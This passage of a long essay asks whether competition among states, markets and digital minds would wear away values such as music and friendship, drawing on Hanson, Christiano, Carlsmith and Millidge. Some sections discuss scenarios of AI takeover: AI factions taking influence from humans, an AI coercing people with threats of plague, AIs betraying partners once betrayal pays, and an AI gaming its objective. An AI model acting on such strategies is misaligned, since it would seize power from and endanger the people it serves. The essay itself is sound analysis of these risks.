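He gives two reasons why this freedom may be temporary. Most societies are now well above subsistence and can tolerate some inefficiency, but growth in income per head may eventually stop. Technology has also changed so quickly that a practice suited to one period often becomes obsolete before it can spread everywhere. If technology stopped improving, there would be enough time for the most effective practices to spread and for competition to eliminate the rest. The danger to values would therefore be greatest after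 innovation ended, rather than during the rapid change that people usually worry about.

### Competition between states

Morgan MacInnes and colleagues argue in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024) that states may also have to choose between what is good for their citizens and what helps them compete. Under competition, they write, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people" (quoted by Kulveit and colleagues). A technology that seems beneficial can, they argue, leave people worse off if it makes unequal societies more competitive.

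Suppose two neighbouring states are equally rich, and one spends a fifth of its output on pensions and parks while the other spends the same share on tanks. If they go to war, the state with more tanks may win and impose its own policies on the other. Looking after people can also be an advantage, because healthy and educated citizens make better workers and soldiers, but only while rulers need people to do those jobs.

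Some evidence suggests that rivalry changes what states do. *Technological Change and the International System*, which covers the past two hundred years, finds that countries adopted new technology faster when power was spread among more rivals. Governments promoted new technology partly because they feared attack or coercion. The study shows that rivalry can push states to adopt what helps them compete, but not that these changes usually harm their citizens.

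In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, elites build up the state's power and society can organise to resist them. The most capable states develop when the two are fairly evenly matched, because each has to keep getting stronger to keep up with the other. Competition between states might then favour countries whose citizens can stand up to their rulers. But this result depends on citizens having the means to resist.

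Selection among states has also been messy. Heldring (2025), in *Historical Government*, finds that governments innovated a great deal and often collapsed, rather than evolving steadily towards the modern kind. A drought or a bad king can bring down a state whether it treats its people well or cruelly. Competition is less reliable at picking out the most effective policies when there are fewer states and their fates depend more on luck. Selection could be more reliable in an economy with billions of digital minds, because there would be far more competitors to select among.

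MacInnes presented his work with Allan Dafoe at a workshop on life after human-level AI in July 2025, and Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI spoke next. In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, one of the organisers calls Patell's talk a direct rebuttal. Patell used evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when successful ones multiply. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Patell argued that under certain conditions, such as when only two states are competing, states can settle into an equilibrium that preserves their citizens' welfare.

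Having only two rival states could help protect citizens' welfare. If each can quickly match any cut the other makes, a cut brings a brief advantage and then leaves both populations worse off, so neither state has much reason to start. With fifty states, the first to make cuts might conquer a weak neighbour before the others reacted.

If Patell is right, Bostrom overstates his case for a singleton. Bostrom expects any state that subsidises eudaemonic activities to fall behind more single-minded rivals, and thinks it might foresee this and abandon the subsidies early. But two powers that could each match the other's cuts might both keep their subsidies. This would still depend on no third power being able to catch up, and one might soon appear when minds can double their numbers in a month.

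## Can those who care about other things keep pace by saving first and spending later?

The digital musician fell behind its neighbour because it spent its investment returns every year, but it could have reinvested them as the neighbour did. If both reinvest everything at 5% for 94 years, each ends up with about 100 times as many shares as it started with, and the musician can then pay for about 100 times as much music every year. A mind that wants there to be a lot of music in the long run has as much reason to save now as a mind that only wants more copies of itself.

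In *Why might the future be good?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2013) uses this reasoning to argue against the fear that evolution will leave nothing but self-interest. Whatever people want the distant future to contain, they will need resources to bring it about, so they have reason to survive, gather wealth and defend it. Someone who hopes to fill the universe with happy people will first compete for land, because otherwise a self-interested rival would take it all. Both will expand as fast as they can, so selection will barely favour one over the other. Christiano concludes that selection favours patience, so the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who care today about what happens then.

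He gives two reasons why history doesn't look much like this. Animals rarely plan backwards from a distant goal, so evolution had to work through short-sighted drives such as hunger. Parents also can't reliably pass on their values, and neither can a charitable foundation, which must keep hiring staff with values of their own. Minds that could plan far ahead and copy themselves exactly would have neither problem.

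The argument for saving first applies much better to some values than to others. Christiano expects preferences about what happens to oneself, at least narrowly understood, to die out. A mind that wants there to be music in a thousand years can wait, but much of friendship and play, such as playing this evening, can't be postponed. Hanson adds in *On Evolved Values* that people who help civilisation at the expense of their own descendants, for example by building a useful bridge, should expect their kind to become a smaller part of the future. To keep pace, altruists would therefore also have to postpone such projects.

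Patient people might also want the wrong things. Christiano guesses that humanity's long-term wishes, taken together, would lead to a future perhaps ten times less good than one guided by his own values, but probably not a thousand times less good. He admits he is judging mostly from academics and intellectuals. The paper *Should we expect the future to be good* challenges all three premises of his argument and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain. People with his values may not gain unusual influence, and might fail to make the future good even if they did. Christiano seems to have stayed fairly hopeful. The announcement *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* lists him as a speaker in May 2026 on "A typical, reasonably-good future", though no text or recording of the talk seems to have appeared.

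### What markets select for

The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied a similar question about which traders would still have any wealth after a very long time. In 1992 they looked at traders who each saved a fixed share of their wealth. Among traders who saved the same share, those who bet as if they were maximising the expected logarithm of their wealth did best. A trader with accurate beliefs but a different attitude to risk could lose out to someone less well informed.

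In a 2006 model where traders chose how much to save, their attitudes to risk no longer affected whether they survived. This result requires complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible future event, and total output that stays within fixed bounds. Survival then depends on the accuracy of a trader's beliefs and on the trader's discount factor, the weight given to next year's consumption relative to this year's.

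Suppose two traders, A and B, have the same beliefs and logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. Each buys claims on future consumption until another credit spent on them is worth no more than a credit spent today. They face the same prices, so only their discount factors (β) can drive their consumption apart:

B's consumption ÷ A's consumption = starting ratio × (β of B ÷ β of A)^t

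If A's discount factor is 0.99, B's is 0.98, and they start with equal consumption, then after about 450 periods B consumes a hundredth as much as A.

| Periods | B's consumption relative to A's | B's consumption if total output is constant (start = 1) | B's consumption if output grows 2% a period (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 36% | 0.53 | 3.9 |
| 200 | 13% | 0.23 | 12 |
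| 454 | 1% | 0.02 | 158 |

Mistaken beliefs can reduce a trader's relative consumption even faster than impatience does. Suppose the traders are equally patient and bet on a fair coin every period, but one of them thinks it comes up heads 60% of the time. That trader's consumption falls relative to the other's by about 2% a period on average, twice as fast as B's did, and reaches a hundredth of the other's in about 225 periods.

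The formula doesn't depend on what the traders consume, so a music lover with a discount factor of 0.99 does exactly as well as a stamp collector with the same factor. This is the most precise form of the save-first argument. But a fitness-maximiser never spends anything on enjoyment, so it behaves like a trader whose discount factor is as close to 1 as possible. Music lovers can keep up with it only if they value music in the far future almost as much as music now.

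The condition about total output matters too. In an economy that grows 3% a year, a trader that prefers level spending will want to spend some of its future wealth early. If its utility is minus 1 divided by its consumption, a common way to model such a trader, its spending eventually grows by only 1.5% a year, even if it is as patient as a rival with logarithmic utility. Its spending falls to a hundredth of the rival's in roughly 300 years. Once growth stops, the difference in their utility functions no longer matters.

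The traders in these models can also survive on almost no consumption, whereas a digital mind has to cover its running costs. If B started with ten times its running costs and total output stayed constant, B could no longer pay for its hardware after about 290 periods, well before its consumption fell to a hundredth of A's.

### Copying and theft

Blume and Easley's result assumes that a fixed group of traders lives forever and that they always honor their contracts. Digital minds could break both assumptions.

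Suppose that running another copy of a skilled mind earns 10% a year, while ordinary shares earn 5%. After about 99 years, a mind that is happy to copy itself will have 100 times the wealth of an equally patient mind that dislikes the idea. In a complete market, the reluctant mind could lend money to other people's copies, as Hanson's investor did for the lawyer, and earn the same 10%. It would lose that option if courts refused to enforce a copy's debts, or if each family of copies paid for new members out of its own savings. Markets also can't be complete for minds that don't exist yet, since a copy could not have bought insurance against being created poor. Blume and Easley showed that when markets are incomplete, traders with wrong beliefs can drive out traders with accurate ones, for instance by overestimating an asset's return and so saving more.

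Theft is a bigger problem for the argument. In the model, a trader who spends a tenth of its wealth on weapons wastes that money, but in a world without secure property, it may use them to take its neighbours' shares. Patient savers would then be saving for someone else. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman argues that selection among emulations would favour groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. That willingness would help in a fight, and a music lover who wants to survive to hear the music could not easily imitate it.

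### Doing whatever the rival does

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) extends the argument from saving to every kind of competition. Christiano imagines a world where humans control 99% of the resources and AI systems with their own goals control 1%. The assumption is that whatever the AIs do to gain influence over the future, a group of humans with similar resources can do something equivalent. The humans need flexible influence, which they can put to any use later, because they don't yet know what they will want.

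If the assumption holds, humans could divide into 99 groups, each as large as the AI faction and using the same strategy. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AIs, giving humans about 99% of the total. Christiano credits this reasoning to the researcher Jessica Taylor. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* describes the general picture as a phase of maximising influence followed by a phase of fulfilling values, though it calls this description a caricature.

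Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may not learn how to build AIs that share their goals. Using a very capable AI would then be a good strategy only for people who shared its goals. Another is that people care about things besides long-run influence. If the AIs put everything they have into gaining influence and humans put in only a tenth of what they have, the AIs end up with about 9% of the total instead of 1%.

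Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage. Once the short-term spenders are no longer competing, the humans who care about the long run can grow as fast as anyone. Wei Dai, who collected the six non-Malthusian scenarios, objected that even one loss of this kind could eliminate much of the value of the universe, especially if people would have cared more about the future after thinking about it longer. Dai also found the word "assumption" misleading, because making it true seemed more like a goal. Christiano answered that he had meant it as a premise for other arguments, and agreed that the goal needed a better name.

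Dai's objection seems right. A fall from 99% to 91% of the influence may be tolerable, but the loss grows with how much people spend before they notice the race. If humans saved only a thousandth of what they had, they would end up with about 9% of the influence, and saving more afterwards would not recover the rest.

### What good values might cost

In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that human workers will be hopelessly uncompetitive in the long run, but that this doesn't settle whether human values will be too. When a parent hires a security guard to look after the children, the guard's labour serves the parent's values. In the same way, very capable AIs might earn money and fight wars for people who then spend the proceeds on something gentler.

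Even if AIs are perfectly obedient, some values might put people at a disadvantage that saving can't remove. Moral constraints are one example, because a rival who is willing to lie and steal has more strategies to choose from. The most effective strategy might also involve suffering or tyranny, which would only deter people who object to them. Someone who stops to consider whether a plan is right may lose to a rival who just goes ahead, even if that rival would have been horrified on reflection.

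People who care about fragile things are also easier to threaten. Humans need clean air and food, so an AI that wanted only paperclips could threaten to release a plague, and the humans might have no equivalent threat to make. Christiano describes a more extreme case where 99% of agents want one thing and 1% want another. The minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. It has little to lose, and the majority would rather keep half than nothing, so if the majority believes the threat, the minority could gain another 49% of the world. The majority can't copy this strategy, but it could say in advance that it won't give in to threats and hope the minority believes it.

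How much these handicaps matter depends partly on the rival. Carlsmith acknowledges that he can always imagine a value system with an advantage over his own. But a rival with moral scruples or vulnerable people to protect would have some of the same handicaps.

### A race that burns the prize

Hanson describes a race to colonise space in which competitors use up the resources they are racing for. He set out the mathematics in a 1998 working paper, "Burning the Cosmic Commons", and described the result in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008). He assumes that nothing travels faster than light, that technology has stopped improving and everyone has it, and that useful resources are concentrated in "oases" such as stars. Colonists land at an oasis, use its resources to build more craft, called seeds, and send them to other oases. Each colony might launch ten seeds or ten trillion, but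 on average only one survives to found another colony.

In the model, a new colony is worth whatever its seeds go on to achieve, so colonists choose how long to stay and how fast to travel with only later colonies in mind. Soon only those using the fastest strategies remain at the frontier. They spend very little on luxuries and ignore what happens to an oasis after they leave. Those who fall behind take bigger gambles to catch up. If everyone only raced, the regions behind the frontier would contain mostly wrecked seeds, abandoned colonies and leftover resources.

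Hanson estimates at least a 5% chance that these assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. This is a modest claim, but the model is useful because it tests the save-first argument against a rival that never switches to spending.

In 2012, Shulman answered the worry about wasted resources. He imagined one civilisation that wanted to fill star systems with happy people and a rival that only wanted to spread. The first could spread almost as fast as the rival and create the happy people afterwards. Its probes would need an extra instruction, which might add a billionth to the data they carried and slow them by a trillionth. When the rival's probes had travelled ten billion light years, the first civilisation's probes would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or less than four days at the speed of light. Chance events, such as a probe hitting a stray rock, would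 matter far more.

Even a trillionth would be decisive over an infinite distance, but the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away from us, so we can reach only those within some billions of light years. Shulman also expects the burning to slow down before the end. Stripping a galaxy to speed up the next wave of probes makes sense while many galaxies are unclaimed, but there is no reason to do it to the last one.

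Hanson agreed that patient colonists could end up with a large share of the unburned resources. They would have to hold a large share of the frontier early on and race as hard as everyone else until they had fallen too far behind to affect the frontier. He thought this would take a great deal of foresight and self-control. It might be easier to program that patience into a probe than to find a human who has it.

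His own model allows this. Colonists can stay competitive for a long time while occasionally leaving a few people behind to develop an oasis, because selection works only weakly against the habit. The settlers' descendants could then repopulate the deserted oases nearby, filling the region with life whose character would depend on who had left settlers. A civilisation that left one colony of musicians for every thousand oases it passed could eventually fill the region with music.

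### Rivals that want only to grow

Carlsmith separates two problems that discussions of competition often treat as one. In the first, competition leaves everybody worse off than some alternative they could have agreed on. In the second, good values lose because they are at a disadvantage, and there is no alternative that both sides prefer.

A simplified race shows the difference. Two civilisations are competing for 100 galaxies, and racing means burning 40% of every galaxy they claim.

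| What they do | Galaxies claimed | Galaxies' worth of resources left to use |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 50 each | 50 each |
| Only one races | 90 for the racer, 10 for the other | 54 for the racer, 10 for the other |
| Both race | 50 each | 30 each |

Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so without an agreement both race and end up with 30. If both want to use the galaxies for something, even things as different as happy people and paperclips, they would gladly sign a treaty that lets each keep 50. Such a treaty would be hard to enforce across thousands of light years, but both would want it to work.

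Carlsmith calls an agent a "locust" if it wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust wouldn't sign a treaty to save resources, because it has no use for the resources saved. The other civilisation could race and keep 30 galaxies' worth of resources, or hold back and keep 10. In either case, the locust's galaxies produce nothing that anybody else values.

No known mind wants this, and Carlsmith accepts that competition may never produce a true locust, though he sees competition pushing toward one. An agent that starts to enjoy growth for its own sake may compete slightly better than one that treats growth as a chore, and over many generations that preference could spread. Savers might also come to enjoy growth for its own sake. A music lover that had spent a thousand years thinking about returns might no longer care about music when the time came to spend.

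### How much a defence advantage would save

One commenter on Carlsmith's talk replied that locusts might not do so much damage, because the commenter thought there was around an 80% chance that defence in space would be much easier than attack. An attacker would have to use enormous resources to cross such large distances in time, while whoever got there first could protect a star system with a small part of its resources. The commenter concluded that leaving locusts completely alone would lose about 20% of the value of the future in expectation.

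The 20% figure is the chance that defence is not so easy, multiplied by a total loss in that case. It also depends on almost nothing being lost when defence is easy. But if locusts claimed half the galaxies first, that half would be lost no matter how well the other half was defended. The commenter accepts that strict measures against locusts would be necessary if defence were hard, or while nobody knew whether it was.

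The case for easy defence also has weaknesses. The most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge incoming weapons, so a civilisation might have to trade efficiency for safety. Some physicists also think that space itself could collapse into a lower-energy state. This collapse, called vacuum decay, would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The commenter put the chance that anyone could trigger it at about 40%, based on what well-informed people had said, but counted it separately because triggering it wouldn't gain anyone resources. If there were a 50% chance that someone would trigger it where possible, the future's expected value would fall by another 20%.

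All these numbers are guesses, and Carlsmith was surprised by how confidently people tell him that defence will win in space. Hanson's settlers do keep their oases, but this isn't independent evidence that defence will win, because he assumed from the start that a developed oasis would not be worth conquering.

### When "later" comes

Keynes's tailor never collected his money because he could always double it by waiting another year. A patient music lover faces the same temptation as long as investments keep growing. If it cares only about the total amount of music, and counts each year's music a little less than the last, it should save while its resources grow faster than the rate at which it discounts future music, and then start spending.

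In space, that moment would arrive fairly soon, because an expanding civilisation's growth slows in the way Bostrom described. With a discount factor of 0.99, the music lover would stop saving after about 300 years of expansion at nearly the speed of light, when growth fell to 1% a year. With a factor of 0.999, it would save for about 3,000 years. An agent that didn't discount at all would keep saving until there was nothing left to claim, which could take billions of years. Music would eventually be plentiful, but anyone who wanted to hear it before then would have gone without.

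A rival that never stops saving will still be there when the music lover starts to spend. Once nobody can claim new territory, the rival can grow only by making better use of what it has or by taking what belongs to others, so the music lover must keep devoting resources to defence. The amount depends on the rival's size and on how much less it takes to defend resources than to seize them. The table shows the share of its resources that the music lover would need for defence if the rival spent everything on attack.

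| Size of rival | Holding costs as much as seizing | Holding is 10 times cheaper | Holding is 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 5 times larger | Cannot hold out | 50% | 5% |
| 50 times larger | Cannot hold out | Cannot hold out | 50% |

In the right-hand column, a music lover can start spending while its rivals are still growing and keep half its resources for music, even against a rival 50 times its size. It would need to watch for rivals that conquered their weaker neighbours, since each conquest would make the next attack harder to resist. In the left-hand column, it can never safely spend anything on music. It would have to put all its resources into weapons for as long as its rival did, so an outsider couldn't tell which of the two loved music.

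## Could competition itself favour values we would recognise?

The music lover and its rival already had their values when they began to compete. But humans evolved through a very long competition, often close to starvation, and came to value friendship, jokes and songs. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in a December 2025 keynote, *When does competition lead to recognisable values?*, that this was no accident and that competition among AIs might produce something similar.

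Millidge contrasts a world with one dominant AI ("AI monotheism") with a world of perhaps trillions of competing AIs ("AI polytheism"). Nothing keeps a dominant AI in check, so if its makers accidentally give it the goal of making paperclips, that goal determines the future. When many AIs compete, their values also depend on what helps them deal with one another. Millidge thinks people have explored this possibility too little, and he doubts Alexander's claim that competition would turn all the AIs into identical maximisers.

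His first example is plankton, which are enormously varied even though they live in fairly uniform water. Their intense Malthusian competition might have been expected to leave a single super-plankton. But an organism has limited energy, so getting better at one thing usually means getting worse at another. Each new species also creates openings for others, such as those that eat it. Selection is also frequency-dependent, meaning that as a species becomes common, others benefit more from specialising against it, which reduces its advantage.

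Plankton are good evidence that competition need not make competitors alike, but Millidge accepts that they presumably have no values. A digital economy could likewise contain many kinds of worker without sustaining values we would recognise, such as a love of music.

### How selfish minds could come to like each other

Suppose two digital translators can check each other's work. Checking costs one credit of time and saves the other translator three credits' worth of complaints, so if both do it, each gains two. A translator that accepts help without returning it gains three, but only once, because its partner then stops helping. If w is the chance after each round that the two will deal with each other again, helping pays when:

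2/(1 − w) ≥ 3, which means w ≥ 1/3

If two parties have a 0.9 chance of meeting again after each round (w = 0.9), steady cooperation earns 20 credits on average and cheating earns three, but if they will never meet again (w = 0), cheating earns more. Hanson's spurs, which are short-lived copies of a mind, would therefore often be tempted to cheat unless other minds held the spur's whole family of copies responsible.

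Working out how to treat each acquaintance takes effort, and mistakes can be harmful. Millidge thinks minds with limited computing power therefore do better with general rules such as "do not steal", which condense a lot of game theory into a few words. Evolution also gave animals innate drives, and humans pass the rules on to each new generation through culture, in ever more abstract forms. Someone who grows up this way can want to be fair for its own sake, even though fairness spread because it was useful.

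On this account, affection and friendship help animals find allies, play and curiosity get them to explore, and anger leads them to punish cheats. Even envy is useful, because it makes individuals resist anyone who becomes powerful enough to ignore the rest. Millidge points out that many other mammals have versions of these drives and that cooperation has evolved independently many times. He thinks societies of AIs might also reinvent something like duty, justice or liberalism. Today's language models have an advantage because they learn about these ideas from human writing.

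Art is largely missing from this list. The argument is strongest for values that help minds get along or learn, and it gives much less reason to expect a digital mind to play the cello alone.

Millidge also thinks these values evolve only under certain conditions, which digital minds might not meet:

| Condition | Why it matters | What could be different for digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A dictator doesn't need allies | One AI could get far ahead of the others |
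| Gains from cooperation | Without them, there is no reason to cooperate | An AI that wants only paperclips may have little to trade with one that wants only staplers |
| A need to deter cheating | Many human values exist to prevent it | AIs might read one another's minds, making cheating impossible |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats must expect consequences later | AIs could remember far longer than humans |
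| Good communication | Large groups need it to cooperate | AIs could share thoughts directly, or even merge |
| Limited computing power | It makes general rules worth having | AIs might calculate exactly when to cheat |

The strongest AI may still be weaker than all the others together, so some inequality would not stop coalitions from forming. If agents could read each other's minds perfectly, cooperation would thrive, but honour and loyalty would lose their purpose. Millidge says a world without cheating would be a kind of utopia, but accepts that many human values would disappear from it.

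He also speculates that minds could join into "super-minds", much as single cells joined to form animals. Since minds would have to agree to join, he thinks super-minds would need values that appealed to many of them. A commenter pointed out that a simple bargain might be enough to get minds to merge. A mind that wants staples and has 1% of the bargaining power can merge with one that wants paperclips, and the resulting mind cares 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples. This benefits both original minds but no one else.

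### When cooperation stops paying

Another commenter raised the most serious objection to Millidge's argument, that a habit learned because it is useful is very different from a value held for its own sake. People drop useful habits easily. A child who asks its parents for lifts stops when it grows up, and someone who has used one kind of calendar for five years can switch after a moment's thought. An AI that cooperated only because cooperation had worked before would betray its partners once it noticed that betrayal worked better. It would not need superintelligence to notice, since ordinary people revise their habits all the time.

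The commenter doesn't think such cooperation counts as friendship, even while it lasts. The person replying, apparently Millidge, largely agrees, saying that competition produced good things in human evolution but does not do so reliably, and that cooperation among AIs need not include humans or lead to values we would call good.

Competition might favour real friendship, because friends make better partners than calculating agents do. If two translators who help each other know which round will be their last, each does better by cheating in that round, but they will keep helping if they care about each other. AIs that could inspect one another's minds might therefore look for partners with real affection. But they might also accept a partner that has no affection and is bound by an unbreakable contract, since it would be just as reliable.

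Other commenters doubted that these values would extend to humans. One wrote that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, but that nobody cares about a corporation for its own sake, and a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another argued that humans cooperate well with one another but have treated other animals badly. These are good reasons to think machines could develop trust and loyalty while humans, or consciousness, disappeared.

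### Hanson's dream time

In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), Hanson argues that our era is unusual. He thinks our descendants will remember it as a brief period when people could act on wildly false beliefs and non-adaptive values, which don't help them survive or reproduce. The title refers to the Aboriginal Australian "dreamtime", the time of legend that sets a society's values and laws.

Wealth is one reason, because rich people can make many mistakes and still live long, happy lives. The world has also changed too fast for instincts to keep up. Hanson thinks humans evolved to spend good times building alliances and reputations through charity, morals and leisure. By the standards of those instincts, the whole modern era is a good time. Our ancestors heard music occasionally, perhaps around a campfire, but we can listen all day to specialists far better than anyone they knew. He expects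 our descendants to be especially baffled that richer people had fewer children.

He argues that most of those descendants will live near subsistence and behave in ways that suit their circumstances, as hunter-gatherers mostly did. He still expects them to be "basically happy". On this view, they would lose the unusual freedom of our era but keep much of what people valued before it, perhaps including music.

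Hanson uses "delusions" for both false beliefs and non-adaptive values, which makes this loss sound smaller than it is. Someone who buys a useless medicine because they think it works is mistaken, but someone who has two children and a piano when they could have afforded four children may not be.

His more recent posts treat stronger selection as a possible remedy. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* argues that norms now change quickly while competition between cultures has become too weak to remove harmful ones. He sees falling fertility as one result, and expects a shrinking population to nearly halt innovation after roughly another half-century's worth of progress. He thinks digital minds could restore competition between cultures, because their wages would fall to subsistence and they could again suffer from poverty, disease and war.

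Hanson is a little more hopeful in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, because he thinks people may let capitalism control much more of the AIs' world than of their own. He worries that people might prevent this by loving AIs so much that they shield them from the market, or by hating them too much. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he warns that humans might effectively enslave digital minds, which could keep them from developing their own cultures and end in a revolt.

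Hanson hopes for much the same selection that Bostrom and Alexander fear, but he doesn't claim that it would favour his own values. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* says he expects the future to discard truth-seeking, which he holds sacred. The essay doubts this because truth-seeking is so useful. Whether truth-seeking survives may depend on the kind of truth. Digital workers would want accurate hardware prices, but they might not pay to find out how the first stars formed.

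### Facts and values in the dispute

*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025) is a reply to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone. In Hanson's summary, they argue that training gives little idea of what an AI will want once it is more powerful, and that joyful or otherwise valuable minds are rare, so AIs are unlikely to have them. He thinks the same argument would count against any descendants changed by training or selection, including human ones. He doubts that joy is so rare or that past training predicts nothing. He also thinks people might be able to keep rewarding and correcting AIs for a long time, rather than having only one early chance to shape them.

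Part of this dispute is about how often competition leads to joy or friendship, which nobody knows because we have only one planet's history to go on. A commenter on Millidge's talk suggested that evolution could have produced tool-using social animals with instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Discussing Hanson's essay, Falk Lieder argued that some odd tastes are predictable. For example, an animal that evolved to detect nutritious food by its sweetness will probably like artificial sweeteners. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess, comedy or monasticism from natural selection alone. If Grunewald is right, competition may reliably produce some kind of play, but none of the forms we love.

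A drive can also produce unexpected behaviour when a more capable mind pursues it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI built to compress its sensory data would do science and make art, since both involve finding patterns. Yudkowsky objected that it could achieve far more compression by building devices that encrypt endless strings of zeros and then reveal the key. Data that had looked random would then compress to almost nothing, and the AI would no longer need science or art.

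People who agreed about the facts could still disagree about whether the result was good. A world of conscious, contented workers who were curious about their jobs, loyal to their colleagues and uninterested in anything else would satisfy someone who thinks only happiness matters, but not someone who also values art for its own sake. One of Hanson's readers imagined showing the modern world to a Stone Age hunter-gatherer, who would find most of it incomprehensible but would still recognise families, love and beauty. A future of empty houses kept spotless by AIs that only wanted to clean would contain nothing the visitor cared about.

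Hanson suspects that some of this concern is hostility towards minds different from ours, which he calls "othering", and he returned to the subject in a September 2026 post, *Don't Other AIs*. Carlsmith finds parts of the charge implausible, but thinks it points to a real discomfort with trying to control the values of everyone who comes after us. The charge has some force against people who would reject any unfamiliar culture, but much less against someone worried about the empty houses, who is objecting to how little would be left.

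### If competition never ends

The save-first argument assumes that music lovers can keep their values while they wait. In 2022, one essayist estimated at least a 30% chance that this assumption would fail because competition would keep reshaping values indefinitely.

The essayist's reason is that agents must keep designing successors more capable than themselves. A mind that cares a great deal about passing on its exact values has to check each new design carefully. One that is happy for its successors to flourish whatever they want can take more risks and expand faster. But a lineage that doesn't check at all soon stops resembling its founder. Suppose checking has these effects in each generation:

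| Checking | Successors per mind | Successors that keep its values | Like-minded successors per mind | Lineage still like-minded after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1.8 | 99% | 1.78 | 82% |
| Light | 1.9 | 95% | 1.81 | 36% |
| None | 2.0 | 85% | 1.70 | 4% |

Light checking produces the most like-minded successors, but after 20 generations nearly two-thirds of the lineage has different goals. The essayist thinks the best amount of checking would be lower where there were unclaimed resources or new kinds of mind to try, because fast expansion would gain more there.

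A perfect copy keeps its values by not improving, so Bostrom's point about exact copying doesn't answer this argument. But the argument holds only if minds can still be improved. If the best possible design were already known, minds could copy it exactly and their values might stop changing.

The same pressure would work against paperclip-maximisers, which also need successors that share a narrow goal. The essayist therefore thinks continuing competition makes human values harder to preserve but total loss less likely. The essayist's rough guess is that a future run by AIs that had evolved like an alien species would be 10% as good as one in which humans stayed in control.

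Competition might also lead to different results depending on where it started. Each agent's best strategy depends on what the others are doing, so many arrangements could be stable. Humans still carry genetic quirks from hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since. People today might therefore influence the long-run future by choosing which minds enter the competition first. The essayist suggests, among other things, creating AIs whose flourishing we would welcome even if they changed, and delaying powerful AI while people work out how to make such AIs. Our influence would be a bit like that of parents, who pass on a good deal to their children without controlling how their grandchildren turn out.

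### What the very poor spend on festivals

If scarcity left people with only useful wants, the poorest people should spend any extra money on food. *The Economic Lives of the Poor*, by Banerjee and Duflo, uses surveys from 13 countries to study people living on about a dollar a day. In Udaipur, a poor district in Rajasthan, India, covered by one of the surveys, 65% of adult men were underweight, and many people had gone without food on at least one day in the previous year.

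More than 99% of extremely poor households in Udaipur spent money on a wedding, a funeral or a religious festival, according to the World Bank's *How do the poor spend their money*. In South Africa, 90% of households living on less than a dollar a day spent money on festivals. *Life on $1 or $2 a day* (2006), a summary of the research, puts the median share of income spent on festivals in Udaipur at 10%. In several countries, the extremely poor also spent about 5% on alcohol and tobacco. Banerjee and Duflo calculate that the typical poor household in Udaipur could have spent up to 30% more on food by giving up alcohol, tobacco and festivals.

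Some of this spending has practical benefits. *Poverty and Public Celebrations in Rural India* (2001), a study of villages in South India, argues that celebrations maintain a family's reputation and its ties of mutual obligation. A family that never invited anyone to a wedding might find nobody willing to help after a bad harvest. Families also compete for status through celebrations, and may spend more just to keep up, like the musicians with their concert halls. Millidge's theory would predict such a mixture, because he thinks people come to enjoy things that also help them cooperate.

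These surveys of what hungry people choose can't show what survives centuries of competition. Many of the poorest populations today are growing, so they are not at subsistence in the Malthusian sense. The longer record is harder to measure, but we know that people made beads and painted caves long before they farmed. A community that keeps a weekly Sabbath also gives up a seventh of its possible working days.

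The Malthusian model suggests how such customs could last. With the numbers used at the start, 100 units of land support 100 people on an income of 1 each. If people need that much to replace themselves but also spend a tenth of their income on festivals, the population settles at 81, with an income of about 1.11 each. A neighbouring valley without festivals would have 19 more people and might win a war over land. But if festivals made the villagers 11% more productive by helping them work together, their valley would also support 100 people, even with the festivals.

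### When minds can be taken apart

In humans, the benefits of a festival are hard to separate from the enjoyment. No parent in Udaipur could raise a child who was trusted by the neighbours and enjoyed company just enough to be useful but no more. An engineer with access to a digital mind's code might be able to do exactly that. Suppose cooperation between neighbours adds 15 credits to every 100 they earn, and they can secure it in different ways:

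| How neighbours keep one another honest | Cost | Gain from cooperation | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Festivals | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Inspecting one another's code | 1 | 15 | 14 |

Competition would favour festivals among villagers who had no other way to sustain cooperation. Minds that could inspect one another could cooperate without festivals, so competition among them would eliminate the festivals and keep the cooperation. The same could happen to friendship and play, even if both had been useful for millions of years. Displays of talent that consume a lot of time or resources face a similar problem when an auditor can test the talent directly.

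The history of poor societies is therefore better evidence about early emulations than about minds built from scratch. An emulation would inherit human pleasures as a bundle, and Hanson expects engineers to find only limited improvements at first. Once engineers understood what each part of the mind did, these pleasures would be less protected. The protection could last longer if some useful abilities depend on enjoyment, for example if a mind that never played was worse at finding new ideas.

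Selection can also favour traits that people like in others. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, quoted in a comment on Hanson's essay, compares AI systems with dogs. Wolves became friendly dogs because humans decided which animals bred, and companies now decide which AIs to develop and release, mostly favouring those that are helpful and pleasant. If clients enjoyed working with a translator that hummed to itself, the humming might survive every edit. But the humming would be safe only while clients paid for it and could tell a translator that liked humming from one that had learned to hum to please them.

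## What happens to AI agents' behaviour when they compete in experiments?

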